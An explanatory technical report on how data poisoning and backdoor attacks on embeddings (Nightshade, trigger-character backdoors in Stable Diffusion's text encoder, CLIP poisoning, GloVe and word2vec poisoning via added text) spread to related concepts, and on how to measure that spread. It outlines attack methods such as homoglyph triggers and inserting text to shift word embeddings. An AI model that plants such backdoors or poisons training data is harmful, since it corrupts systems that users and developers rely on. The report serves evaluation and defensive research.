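# How poisoning and backdoors in learned embeddings spread to related concepts

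## Embeddings, poisoning and the three places an effect can spread

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds corrupted examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this in *Nightshade* to text-to-image generators, which turn a typed description (a prompt) into a picture. In one case, the corrupted examples taught a generator to draw cats when the prompt mentioned a dog. The attack targeted only the word "dog", but the poisoned generator also drew the wrong images for "puppy" and "husky".

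Shan and colleagues call this bleed-through, and other papers speak of side effects. This report uses "spread" for any change in a model's treatment of related concepts that the attack did not directly train. Spread makes a poisoned model harder to work around. If the damage were limited to the word "dog", the company running the generator could avoid it by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in every prompt. Shan and colleagues therefore count spread as a strength of Nightshade, which they offer to artists and publishers as a way to deter companies from training on their pictures without permission. For an attacker who wants to stay hidden, spread is a drawback, because odd behaviour on ordinary prompts can reveal the attack.

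### Embeddings and closeness

A neural network computes with numbers, so a model must represent a word, a prompt or an image as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The network that produces this list from a text or an image is called an encoder. As training adjusts the encoder, inputs with similar meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings. If we treat each embedding as the coordinates of a point, "dog" and "puppy" are close together and "teapot" is farther away.

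How near depends on the ruler. Cosine similarity compares directions. Draw an arrow from the origin to each point, and it is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and $\|a\|$ is the length of the arrow to $a$. The result ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the straight-line distance $\|a-b\|$ between the two points.

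Suppose a toy encoder represents each word with two numbers, where a real one uses hundreds: dog = (3, 4), puppy = (4, 3), teapot = (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. For dog and puppy, the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the L2 distance is √2, about 1.4. For dog and teapot, the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and the distance is √50, about 7.1. By both measures, dog is closer to puppy than to teapot. Doubling puppy to (8, 6) doesn't change its direction, so its cosine with dog is still 0.96, but the distance grows to √29, about 5.4.

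Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes the disagreement, because then $\|a-b\|^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$ and either number gives the other. No two points can then be more than 2 apart. Shan and colleagues count two concepts as related when their L2 distance is under 4.8, a cut-off they took from distances between synonyms, so their embeddings clearly aren't scaled to length 1. Converting a distance from their paper into a cosine therefore requires knowing the embeddings' lengths.

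Those distances come from the text encoder of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million captioned images in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together by contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ captioned images, computes all $N \times N$ cosine similarities between images and captions, and adjusts both encoders to raise the $N$ that belong to real pairs and lower the $N^2-N$ that do not. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives over a billion wrong pairings per step. Photographs with "puppy" in the caption look a lot like photographs with "dog" in the caption, and captions that have to match similar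 pictures tend to end up with similar embeddings, so CLIP can place the two words close together without any explicit information that a puppy is a young dog.

### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator often used to test these attacks. Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through CLIP's text encoder. The output is a sequence of embeddings, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), as described in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). When CLIP itself compares captions with images, it represents each whole caption as a single embedding. In a paper, "the embedding of a prompt" can therefore mean either the sequence or the single embedding.

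Next comes the denoiser, in Stable Diffusion a network of a type known as a U-Net. Generation starts from random noise. The denoiser removes a little of the noise at each of many steps until what remains is a compressed version of an image, and a decoder then expands this into pixels. To teach the denoiser its job, the trainer compresses a real image, adds some noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and adjusts the network to make

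$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\|^2$$

small on average. Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess at the noise, $t$ is the step, which fixes how much noise there is, and $\tau(y)$ is the encoded caption $y$. The caption is in there because it helps: a blur is easier to clean up if one knows it should be a dog.

The prompt reaches the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished image supplies a vector, the query, and each token of the prompt supplies two, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

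$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Cross-attention compares a location's query with every token's key, divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep them in a reasonable range, and uses a softmax to turn them into weights that add up to 1. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. For "a dog in the snow", the patch where an animal is forming should put most of its weight on "dog". The keys and values are the token embeddings multiplied by matrices, $K=W_K\,\tau(y)$ and $V=W_V\,\tau(y)$, and in this design the denoiser gets no other information about the prompt. If two tokens have nearly the same embedding, they also have nearly the same keys and values, so the denoiser has little information to tell them apart.

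Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 860 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its text encoder has about 123 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and tripled the size of the denoiser, a U-Net. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) reports that SD3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, and that Imagen and PixArt encode prompts with T5-XXL, a text encoder of 4.7 billion parameters, instead of the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. "Dog" and "puppy" may therefore be closer together in one generator than in another, and a finding about one encoder may not apply to others.

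An attack can change either the encoder or the denoiser. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. In their scenario, a user downloads the tampered encoder from a model-sharing site and uses it in an otherwise unmodified generator. Shan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can post pictures and captions on the web for a company to collect but has no access to the training. The poisoned data then alters whichever weights the company updates.

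Where the damage occurs depends on which weights are trained. In the original design by Rombach and colleagues, the text encoder and the denoiser train together, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained text encoder from CLIP. If the trainer keeps that encoder frozen, "dog" has the same embedding after the attack as before, and all of the damage must be in the denoiser. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) divide attacks into encoder-side and denoiser-side and call Nightshade encoder-side. I would not rely on that label, because Nightshade's poison goes into the training data of the whole generator, and Shan and colleagues looked for the internal change in the cross-attention layers.

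### Poisoning without a trigger, and backdoors

Nightshade needs no special input, so anyone who types "dog" gets a picture of a cat. Here "dog" is the poisoned concept and "cat" is the target, which the model produces instead. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that should appear only when the input contains a trigger. Some of the triggers Struppek and colleagues use are single characters, such as the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks just like the Latin "o" but has a different computer code. A prompt that contains it can make their tampered encoder ignore the rest of the text, so that the image model produces a picture the attacker chose. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction for attacks on CLIP, where targeted poisoning aims at one particular image and a backdoor aims at any image that carries a small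 patch.

"Poisoning" refers to an attack made through the training data, while "backdoor" refers to a behaviour set off by a trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the victim's training data, as Struppek and colleagues did by retraining an encoder themselves. For the study of spread, whether an attack has a trigger matters more than how it was carried out. If there is no trigger, spread widens an effect that is already visible. A backdoor, however, should leave prompts without the trigger unchanged, and the attacker has good reason to keep them that way, so any change on those prompts means the backdoor isn't working as designed.

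Some attacks fall in between. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the trigger is a concept that the image already contains. If the concept were water, every photograph of a lake would set off the backdoor, and it would be hard to say whether the attacker had planted a trigger or corrupted how the model represents water.

### Where to look for spread

The dog example shows spread around the poisoned concept. The poison ties "dog" to cats, and the neighbours to test include "puppy", "husky" and "hound". A prompt for one of these neighbours can go wrong by producing a cat or a garbled dog. Choosing neighbours by embedding distance gives a different list from choosing them by association. Shan and colleagues point out that "a dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the text embedding space, one being an object and the other a genre, though they go together in many contexts.

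Spread can also occur around the target. Chen and Zhu study a backdoor in which the character "6" makes the model produce black-and-white pictures. Planting this backdoor may damage the model's ability to produce that style on request, so that the prompt "a grayscale photo of a cat", which contains no "6", gives a colour picture. This effect is stranger than the one on puppies and probably needs a different explanation. The dog poison pushes "dog" towards cats, and "puppy" may get carried along, but nobody trained "grayscale" towards anything else.

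The third place an effect can spread is around the trigger, to inputs that resemble it. A backdoor set off by a Cyrillic "о" might also be set off by a Greek "ο". Both letters look almost identical to the Latin "o", but the encoder receives character codes, which differ for all three, so letters that look alike are not necessarily close to the encoder. Struppek and colleagues also allow a whole word as the trigger, and its synonyms and misspellings might set off the backdoor too. If the effect does spread in these ways, people could set off the backdoor by accident.

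The same word can belong to different neighbourhoods in different papers. For Shan and colleagues, "puppy" is a neighbour of the poisoned concept. In one of Chen and Zhu's tests, dogs are the trigger's target, so "a puppy" is a neighbour of the target. When Chen and Zhu reproduce Nightshade, they label "dog" the trigger and examine prompts about cats as the neighbours. Both papers test what Nightshade does to related prompts, but one looks at puppies and huskies and the other at cats, so agreement between them would not be a replication.

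Papers often test only one of these places. Shan and colleagues concentrate on the neighbours of the poisoned concept, while Chen and Zhu concentrate on the neighbours of the target. Chen and Zhu also complain that most evaluations of backdoors in image generators test whether the trigger works and whether the pictures still look good, and neither test separately measures effects on neighbours of any kind.

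A poisoned model may also draw bad puppies because it draws everything badly. This general damage does not depend on closeness between concepts. Shan and colleagues cause it deliberately by running many separate attacks on one model, until it draws even untargeted prompts such as "a person" or "seashell" badly. Telling general damage from spread requires control prompts, which match the neighbouring prompts in form but are unrelated in meaning. Chen and Zhu combine the same twenty subjects, such as a woman, a bridge or a cake, with descriptors such as "grayscale photo" and with neutral ones such as "studio photo". If both sets get worse by the same amount, the closeness of "grayscale" to the target does not explain the damage. Controls are sometimes harder to choose. Shan and colleagues suggest that a generator settles the coarse features of a picture before the fine ones, and that poisoning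 "fantasy art" may therefore slightly worsen all artwork. If so, an oil portrait would be a poor control prompt for that attack.

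## How the spread is measured

A test for spread compares two models that are identical except for the attack. Chen and Zhu use the same architecture for the clean and attacked models, which differ only in the weights that the attack trains. For example, when they reproduce the backdoor of Struppek and colleagues, they retrain only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, so any change in the pictures must come from the encoder. They then give both models the same prompts, some about related concepts and some as controls.

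The starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed, has to match too. With different seeds, even the same model would draw two different pictures of a puppy. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, studied methods that remove a concept from a generator. They gave the edited and unedited models identical seeds and generated four pictures for each of 5,056 prompts. Matching the seeds doesn't remove all random variation, because a slight change in the weights can still lead to a different composition that suits the prompt equally well. Generating several pictures per prompt helps average this out.

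The tester then measures how far the embeddings moved and how much worse the pictures got, and repeats both measurements on a third model that had harmless training instead of the attack.

### Drift in the embedding, change in the picture

For the embeddings, Chen and Zhu define the Semantic Drift Score of a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

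where $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the embeddings from the clean and the backdoored encoder. A score of 0 means that the embedding still has the same direction, and a score of 1 means that it has turned by a right angle. If the cosine is 0.95, the score is 0.05. That looks tiny, but the angle whose cosine is 0.95 is about 18 degrees. Even a score of 0.02 corresponds to more than 11 degrees.

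The score doesn't depend on the embedding's length. An embedding that doubled in length without changing direction would score 0, even though the denoiser would receive different keys and values. Chen and Zhu therefore also plot the length of the difference $f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$, which captures changes in both length and direction.

Struppek and colleagues had already used nearly the same quantity, the average cosine similarity between the clean and poisoned encoders' embeddings of 10,000 ordinary captions, to check that their backdoor was hard to notice. Their training includes a term that raises this similarity on ordinary captions, so a high value is expected there and is weak evidence about how the encoder treats unusual captions.

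For the pictures, Chen and Zhu use the change in CLIP score:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{bd}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $I_{\text{bd}}$ and $I_{\text{clean}}$ are the pictures that the attacked and clean models generate for prompt $x$, and $s$ is the similarity that a separate, clean CLIP model assigns to a prompt and a picture. A negative value means that the attacked model's picture fits the prompt less well than the clean model's. The scoring model has to be separate because an attacked encoder would distort the score as well as the picture.

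Shan and colleagues measured an average CLIP score of 0.33 for a clean SDXL and 0.20 for a model that outputs random noise, so a drop of 0.10 would take a prompt most of the way from a good match to noise. Absolute scores also vary from prompt to prompt when the pictures are equally good. Chen and Zhu therefore set no pass mark and compare each prompt with itself, subtracting one score from the other to cancel the prompt's usual level. The subtraction can't reveal mistakes that don't lower the CLIP score, such as when a picture contains the right objects but gives the colours to the wrong ones.

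Neither measurement can replace the other. An attack on the denoiser alone can make the pictures wrong while leaving every prompt's drift at exactly 0. Conversely, if an embedding moves by $\delta$ but both $W_K\delta$ and $W_V\delta$ are close to zero, the keys and values stay nearly the same and the picture will hardly change. Chen and Zhu found that a backdoor aimed at dogs had measurable drift on related prompts but no detectable average change in CLIP score.

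### What harmless training does

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, always moves embeddings a little. A tester who compares only a clean and an attacked model will therefore blame the attack for some changes that ordinary fine-tuning would also have caused.

As a control, Struppek and colleagues set the weight of the backdoor term to zero, so that the encoder trained only to imitate its clean original. They measured how well each encoder's embeddings of class names matched photographs from ImageNet-V2, a standard test set for image classification. The clean encoder ranked the right class first for 69.82% of the photographs, the backdoored encoders for 69.24% on average, and the control for 69.11%. The average cosine similarity to the clean encoder's embeddings was 0.98 for the backdoored encoders and 0.99 for the control. The small loss of accuracy and about half of the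 fall in cosine similarity would therefore have occurred without a backdoor.

Chen and Zhu also train a harmless model for reference, fine-tuning the clean encoder on general captioned images and scoring it on general prompts. This shows how far ordinary training moves ordinary prompts, but not whether prompts such as "a grayscale photo of a cat" are fragile under any training. Checking that would require testing the harmless model on those prompts.

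A better design tests both the attacked model and the harmlessly trained one on the neighbour and control prompts. Suppose that after the attack the neighbours lose 0.030 in CLIP score and the controls lose 0.005, while after harmless training the losses are 0.010 and 0.004, respectively. The gap between neighbours and controls is 0.025 in the attacked model and 0.006 in the harmless one, so the attack accounts for the remaining 0.019. This comparison requires that the harmless run use the same number of training steps and learning rate as the attack, and a similar amount of data.

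### Pools of 120 prompts

Chen and Zhu combine their 20 subjects with 6 descriptors to make 120 prompts per pool. For a backdoor that targets black-and-white pictures, each descriptor is for a photo or image called "grayscale", "monochrome", "black and white" or "black-and-white". The control pool combines the same subjects with "photo", "image", "portrait photo", "close-up photo", "studio photo" and "high quality photo". For a backdoor that targets dogs, they keep the control descriptors and replace the subjects with 20 breeds and other words for dogs.

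Using the same subjects in both pools is a good idea, because a model that had become bad at bridges would then be bad at them in both. But a neutral descriptor such as "studio photo" is a poor control for the fact that "grayscale photo" asks for a style. If the attack weakened all requests for a style, the neighbours would get worse and "studio photo" would not, which would look like spread around black and white in particular. Chen and Zhu also have a pool of blurry pictures, which could serve as a second control. The general subject list contains "a dog" and "a cat", which are harmless in a test of a style, but a tester would have to remove them from the controls for an attack on dogs.

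Each pool yields 120 numbers per measurement, which can be plotted in several ways. An empirical cumulative distribution curve shows, for each value, the share of prompts at or below it. If the neighbours' curve for the change in CLIP score lies to the left of the controls' curve, the neighbours' scores fell more. A kernel density plot is a smoothed histogram, and a violin plot is the same curve turned on its side and mirrored. All three can show details that an average can't, such as a few prompts failing badly while the rest barely change.

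To judge whether the two groups differ by more than luck, Chen and Zhu use Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between the averages by the gap's expected random error:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_n-\bar{x}_c}{\sqrt{s_n^2/N_n+s_c^2/N_c}}$$

The subscripts $n$ and $c$ stand for neighbours and controls. For each group, $\bar{x}$ is the average, $s$ is the standard deviation (the typical distance of a value from the average) and $N$ is the number of prompts. Welch's t-test, unlike Student's, allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. This suits the problem because an attack may scatter the neighbours' scores much more than the controls'.

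Suppose the neighbours' CLIP scores change by −0.020 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the controls' scores change by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With 120 prompts in each group, the standard error of the difference in averages is about 0.0046 and $t$ is about −4.4. If the true averages were equal, a gap this large would turn up about once in 50,000 tries.

That calculation treats the 120 prompts as independent, but many are nearly identical. "A black and white photo of a cat" and "a black-and-white photo of a cat" differ by two hyphens, so the second result adds very little to the first. Statisticians correct for such clusters by multiplying the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation inside it. If the six prompts for each subject had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 3.5, and the 120 prompts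 would carry as much information as about 34 independent ones. Then $t$ would shrink to about −2.3, and a gap this large would turn up by luck about once in 50 tries, which is still some evidence, but much weaker.

One remedy is to average over the six descriptors for each subject and compare the 20 neighbour averages with the 20 matching control averages. A second problem is that all the prompts go through one attacked model, so adding more can only show that this particular encoder is damaged. A claim about the attack in general needs several encoders trained separately. Struppek and colleagues trained five for each setting in their main comparison.

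The t-test also compares only averages. If 5 of 120 prompts collapse and the others don't change, $t$ may be small, so a small $t$ doesn't show that the neighbours are unaffected.

### Three ways to define a neighbour

So far the neighbours have been a given list, but someone has to choose them, and the choice can decide what the test finds.

Measuring the distance between text embeddings takes the least computation. Shan and colleagues sort concepts into bands by their L2 distance from the poisoned concept, while Saha and colleagues use the cosine between CLIP text embeddings. Neither measure requires images, so a tester can rank thousands of words quickly.

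Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, look at pictures instead. In their attack, the prompt "a photo of a cat" yields a hateful meme. To find out how close another prompt $q$ is to the poisoned prompt $p$, they have the clean model draw 100 pictures for each and compute

$$S(q,p)=\frac{1}{|I_q|\,|I_p|}\sum_{i\in I_q}\sum_{j\in I_p}\cos\big(E(i),E(j)\big)$$

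where $I_q$ and $I_p$ are the two sets of pictures and $E$ is the image encoder of BLIP, another model trained on images and text. The result is the average over 10,000 pairs, and they repeat the whole procedure five times.

By this measure, cats and trucks have a similarity of 60.49%, the lowest of any concept that Wu and colleagues compared with cats. They conclude that the generator treats the two as fairly similar even though people don't, and they use this to explain why prompts about trucks also produced the meme. I doubt that the number is enough to support this. Both sets of pictures came from prompts of the form "a photo of a", and an image encoder may give any two such pictures a substantial similarity. Without the score of an unrelated pair for comparison, we can use the order of the concepts but not the absolute percentage.

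The third way relies on categories that people already use, such as Chen and Zhu's list of dog breeds. Shan and colleagues took 195 artists associated with 28 styles, poisoned a style, and asked for paintings by its artists without naming the style, as in "a painting by Picasso" after an attack on cubism. Saha and colleagues arranged 79 everyday objects under 11 broader headings such as "vehicle", and added sizes, colours and materials below each object. They also counted edits, so "red car" is one edit from "car" and "small red wooden car" is three.

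These definitions can rank the same concepts differently. Shan and colleagues give "wolf" as a neighbour of "dog" in meaning, but a list built like Chen and Zhu's would leave it out because a wolf is neither a breed of dog nor another word for one. A list of breeds treats a husky and a chihuahua equally, but the husky probably looks more like a wolf in pictures. A comparison of pictures could also place birds close to aeroplanes, since both tend to appear as winged shapes against the sky, while a human hierarchy would group birds with cats. The difference may be larger still for art. An artist's name and the name of a style are different sorts of phrase and may have distant embeddings, even when the paintings look much alike.

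The best definition of relatedness depends partly on where the attack does its damage. Text embeddings are a natural choice if the attack changes the text encoder. If it changes the denoiser, picture similarity may be a better guide, since the denoiser learns what things look like. In either case, testers should measure relatedness on the clean model and fix the definition before looking at the damage. An attack moves embeddings and changes pictures, so distances measured afterwards would already include its effects.

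Wu and colleagues measure the side effect as the similarity between the poisoned model's pictures and the meme. Part of the difference between dogs and trucks on this measure may predate the attack, because a dog may already resemble a cartoon face more than a truck does. Subtracting the similarity between the clean model's pictures and the meme would remove that part.

### Why averages over a whole benchmark hide local damage

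Papers on backdoors usually report how the attacked model does on a large collection of general captions, often from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with descriptions. Such a number can look fine while a small group of prompts is ruined. If 0.5% of the prompts lose 0.10 in CLIP score and the others lose nothing, the average falls by

$$0.005\times 0.10=0.0005$$

Suppose the change in score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average over 10,000 prompts has a random error of 0.0003, so a fall of 0.0005 is hard to distinguish from chance. With 120 prompts drawn entirely from the damaged group, the fall is 0.10 and the random error is about 0.003, so the fall is easy to detect even after correcting for clusters.

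The average cosine of 0.98 that Struppek and colleagues report also doesn't show how the change is distributed across captions. The average would be 0.98 if every caption had a cosine of 0.98, or if 98% of the caption embeddings hadn't moved and 2% had turned by a right angle.

Another common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is also limited because it ignores the prompts. It compares the means and covariances of image features between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, and a lower value is better. If a model drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every equally common cat prompt, its FID could stay the same. In Struppek and colleagues' experiments, FID rose from 17.05 to 17.54 after the backdoor and to 17.68 in the run without one.

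Chen and Zhu argue that these averages explain why earlier work reported so little harm from backdoors. The arithmetic supports them, but averages do catch an effect that spreads widely. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 20 copies and variants of one meme, its FID on 2,000 MS-COCO captions went from 40.4 to 91.9. (Their clean value isn't comparable with Struppek and colleagues' 17.05, because the models and the numbers of pictures differ.)

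Testing only the neighbours has the opposite drawback. A test using only black-and-white prompts measures how bad the damage is for those prompts, but not how often users would run into it. If one user in a thousand asks for such a picture, the average over ordinary prompts more fairly reflects what most people experience.

### Encoders that use different coordinates

The drift score assumes that both encoders use the same coordinates. This is reasonable when the attacker starts from the clean encoder's weights and adjusts them, as Struppek and colleagues do. The assumption fails when the encoders were trained separately, because contrastive training depends only on dot products between embeddings of the same model, and rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change any dot product (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*).

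Rotating every vector in the toy encoder by a quarter turn moves dog from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and puppy from (4, 3) to (−3, 4). The cosine between dog and puppy is still 0.96, but the cosine between the old and new dog vectors is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. The drift score for dog is therefore 1, although the word's relation to every other word is unchanged.

Procrustes alignment undoes the rotation before the comparison. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes it, the method finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises

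$$\|XR-Y\|_F$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two encoders' embeddings of the same inputs, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the points but can't stretch them, so it preserves lengths and angles within each encoder's embeddings. The solution can be computed directly as $R=UV^T$, where $U\Sigma V^T$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^TY$.

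A rotation is enough to align the two encoders when the same inputs are similar in both. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models have nearly the same dot products, an orthogonal matrix can align them closely. Gupta and colleagues found that this works well for independently trained CLIP-type models after subtracting each model's average embedding. A rotation fitted on images alone also aligned the text embeddings. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, the method requires embeddings of the same size, a linear relation between them, and paired examples. Pairs are easy to get here because both encoders can process the same inputs. Gupta and colleagues relax the size requirement by using a rectangular matrix.

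The inputs used to fit the rotation affect the measured spread. If they include the neighbours, the rotation may hide some of the damage the tester is trying to measure. Chen and Zhu avoid this in their test of an image encoder by fitting the rotation on unrelated controls. But a rotation fitted on the controls will align the controls best. With 512 numbers per embedding and only 120 controls, the fit would leave many directions undetermined, and neighbours could appear to drift more than controls even between two clean encoders. It is safer to fit the rotation on one set of controls and compare the neighbours with another.

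Alignment is sometimes the wrong choice because it can hide damage. A frozen denoiser expects the original coordinates, so an encoder whose outputs had all been rotated would be useless to it, yet that encoder's drift after alignment would be 0.

### Errors of the judging model

Most of these tests use another model to decide whether a picture is right, and that model makes mistakes. Shan and colleagues have a CLIP classifier label each picture as one of 91 objects or one of 30 styles, and count the attack as successful when the label isn't the poisoned concept. Even clean generators are counted as successfully attacked up to 8% of the time, so an attack success rate of 5% on a distant concept is not evidence of damage.

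Saha and colleagues used four models to judge the pictures. All four accepted about 92% of the unedited generator's pictures, so the baseline for an edited generator is 92%, not 100%. The agreement between the four is reassuring, but models trained on similar captioned pictures may make the same mistakes.

Shan and colleagues showed 185 participants 20 pictures each and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately the prompt described each picture. People generally rated the attacks as more successful than the classifier did. With 500 mislabelled pictures in the training data of a generator trained from scratch, the success rate was 82% by human judgement and 77% by CLIP. One likely reason is that a classifier will still label a dog with six legs as a dog. In a related test of Nightshade with 50 poisoned samples, participants considered only 20% of the pictures that counted as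 correct to be usable. For a neighbour such as "puppy", a classifier may therefore miss damage that users would notice.

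## Changing a single word's vector

The simplest kind of embedding is a lookup table. Each word has its own row of numbers, and looking up "dog" returns the same row whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Overwriting that row has a limited effect on related words. The row for "puppy" stays the same, but its closeness to "dog" changes because closeness depends on both rows. An attacker who poisons the training text instead of the finished table changes the data from which every row is learned.

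### From counts to vectors

GloVe and word2vec, two popular methods for building such tables, rely on which words appear near each other. GloVe first goes through a large text and computes a count $C_{uv}$ for every pair of words $u$ and $v$. Two words that are $d$ words apart add $1/d$ to the count, and pairs outside a fixed window add nothing. GloVe then gives each word a word vector $w_u$ and a context vector $c_u$, and adjusts them to minimise

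$$\sum_{u,v} g(C_{uv})\,\big(w_u\cdot c_v+b_u+b'_v-\log C_{uv}\big)^2$$

The numbers $b_u$ and $b'_v$ account for how common each word is, and $g$ gives frequent pairs more weight, up to a cap. The final embedding is the sum $e_u=w_u+c_u$.

Skip-gram, a member of the word2vec family, goes through the text one pair at a time. It raises the dot product $w_u\cdot c_v$ when $v$ appears near $u$ and lowers it for words drawn at random. The result is closely related to GloVe's. If the vectors could be as long as necessary, the best solution would be

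$$w_u\cdot c_v=\max\left\{\log\frac{C_{uv}\,Z}{k\,C_u\,C_v},\;0\right\}$$

where $C_u$ is the total of $u$'s counts, $Z$ is the total of all counts and $k$ is the number of random words per real pair. The logarithm is large when two words appear together more often than their frequencies would suggest. Skip-gram discards the context vectors and uses $w_u$ alone as the embedding.

Two words can be close for different reasons. Words that often appear together, such as "polar" and "bear", have first-order proximity. Words that appear in the same contexts, such as "horrible" and "terrible", have second-order proximity. These two rarely appear together, because using both would be redundant. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that "terrible" was among the three words closest to "horrible" in a GloVe table trained on Wikipedia, with a cosine of 0.8, but came 3,675th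 when they ranked words by how much more often than chance they appeared next to "horrible".

GloVe's formula explains how two words that never meet can end up close. The word vector $w_u$ appears only in the terms for $u$'s own row of counts. If two words have the same row, they have the same terms, so training pushes their vectors to nearly the same place. Since the final embedding adds the two vectors, the dot product of two embeddings splits into

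$$e_u\cdot e_v=(w_u\cdot c_v+c_u\cdot w_v)+(w_u\cdot w_v+c_u\cdot c_v)$$

The first bracket mostly reflects first-order proximity, and the second mostly reflects second-order proximity. Shared contexts matter more in Skip-gram because its embeddings contain only word vectors.

### Moving a word by adding text

Schuster and colleagues asked whether someone who can add text to a public source such as Wikipedia could choose where a word ends up. They describe their attack as the first to poison embeddings that other models then build on. It needs a way to predict embedding distances from counts, because retraining the table after every trial change would take too long. Their prediction averages the two kinds of proximity:

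$$\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(u,v)=\frac12\,\frac{M_{uv}}{N_{uv}}+\frac12\cos(M_u,M_v)$$

Here $M_{uv}=\max\{\log C_{uv}-B_u-B_v,\,0\}$ is the count corrected for how common both words are, $M_u$ is the whole row for $u$, and $N_{uv}$ scales the first term to lie between 0 and 1. Across 250,000 word pairs, this prediction correlated at 0.56 with the actual cosines in GloVe, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Schuster and colleagues point out that even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that changing the counts moves the vectors, so they changed the counts, retrained the table and measured the result.

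The attack has two possible aims. One is to make a source word $s$ one of the closest neighbours of a chosen word. The other is to move $s$ from one group of words to another, which means raising

$$J(s)=\frac{1}{|P|+|N|}\Big(\sum_{t\in P}\cos(e_s,e_t)-\sum_{t\in N}\cos(e_s,e_t)\Big)$$

where $P$ contains the words that $s$ should approach and $N$ the words it should leave.

In their main test, Schuster and colleagues picked 100 random pairs of fairly common words and tried to move the first word of each pair close to the second. Before the attack, the first word's median rank among the second word's neighbours was about 192,000 in a GloVe vocabulary of 400,000. After they added at most 1,250 short word sequences per pair to the training text, the median rank was 2, the average cosine similarity had risen by 0.64, and 72 of the 100 first words were among the second word's ten nearest neighbours.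 The attack was less effective on skip-gram, where the median rank fell from about 183,000 to 37, or to 10 with twice as much added text.

The type of proximity mattered, as expected from the formulas. When the added text only placed the two words side by side, the median rank was 3 in GloVe but 1,079 in skip-gram. When it gave them shared contexts, the median rank was 4 in GloVe and 37 in skip-gram.

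The poisoned tables also misled systems built on them. One was a résumé search engine that expands each query with the nearest neighbours of its words. Schuster and colleagues put a made-up word in a résumé and made that word the nearest neighbour of a term such as "iOS". In searches for the term alone, with one neighbour added per word, the résumé's median rank improved from 88 to 1. They also moved company names towards place names to mislead a program that finds and classifies names in tweets. Before the attack, the program labelled 12 of the companies as companies and 4 as places. After the strongest attack, it labelled 6 as companies and 19 as places. In a third test, they made invented English words translate as chosen words in other languages. This worked for 72% of the words that the Spanish system had translated correctly, compared with 51% for German and 58% for Italian.

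### Four words and three contexts

A small table shows how such an attack affects the other words. Suppose we count how often each of four words appears near "leash", "whiskers" and "warm", and use the raw counts as its vector. The attacker adds text in which "dog" appears near "whiskers" 15 times and near "warm" 3 times.

| | leash | whiskers | warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, before | 8 | 4 | 1 |
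| dog, after | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| puppy | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| cat | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| teapot | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The dog vector has length 9 before the attack and 21 after it. The cosine between dog and cat is therefore (16 + 24 + 3)/(9 × 7) = 0.68 before and (16 + 114 + 12)/(21 × 7) = 0.97 after. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| dog and puppy | 0.98 | 0.77 |
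| dog and cat | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| dog and teapot | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| puppy and cat | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| puppy and teapot | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| cat and teapot | 0.43 | 0.43 |

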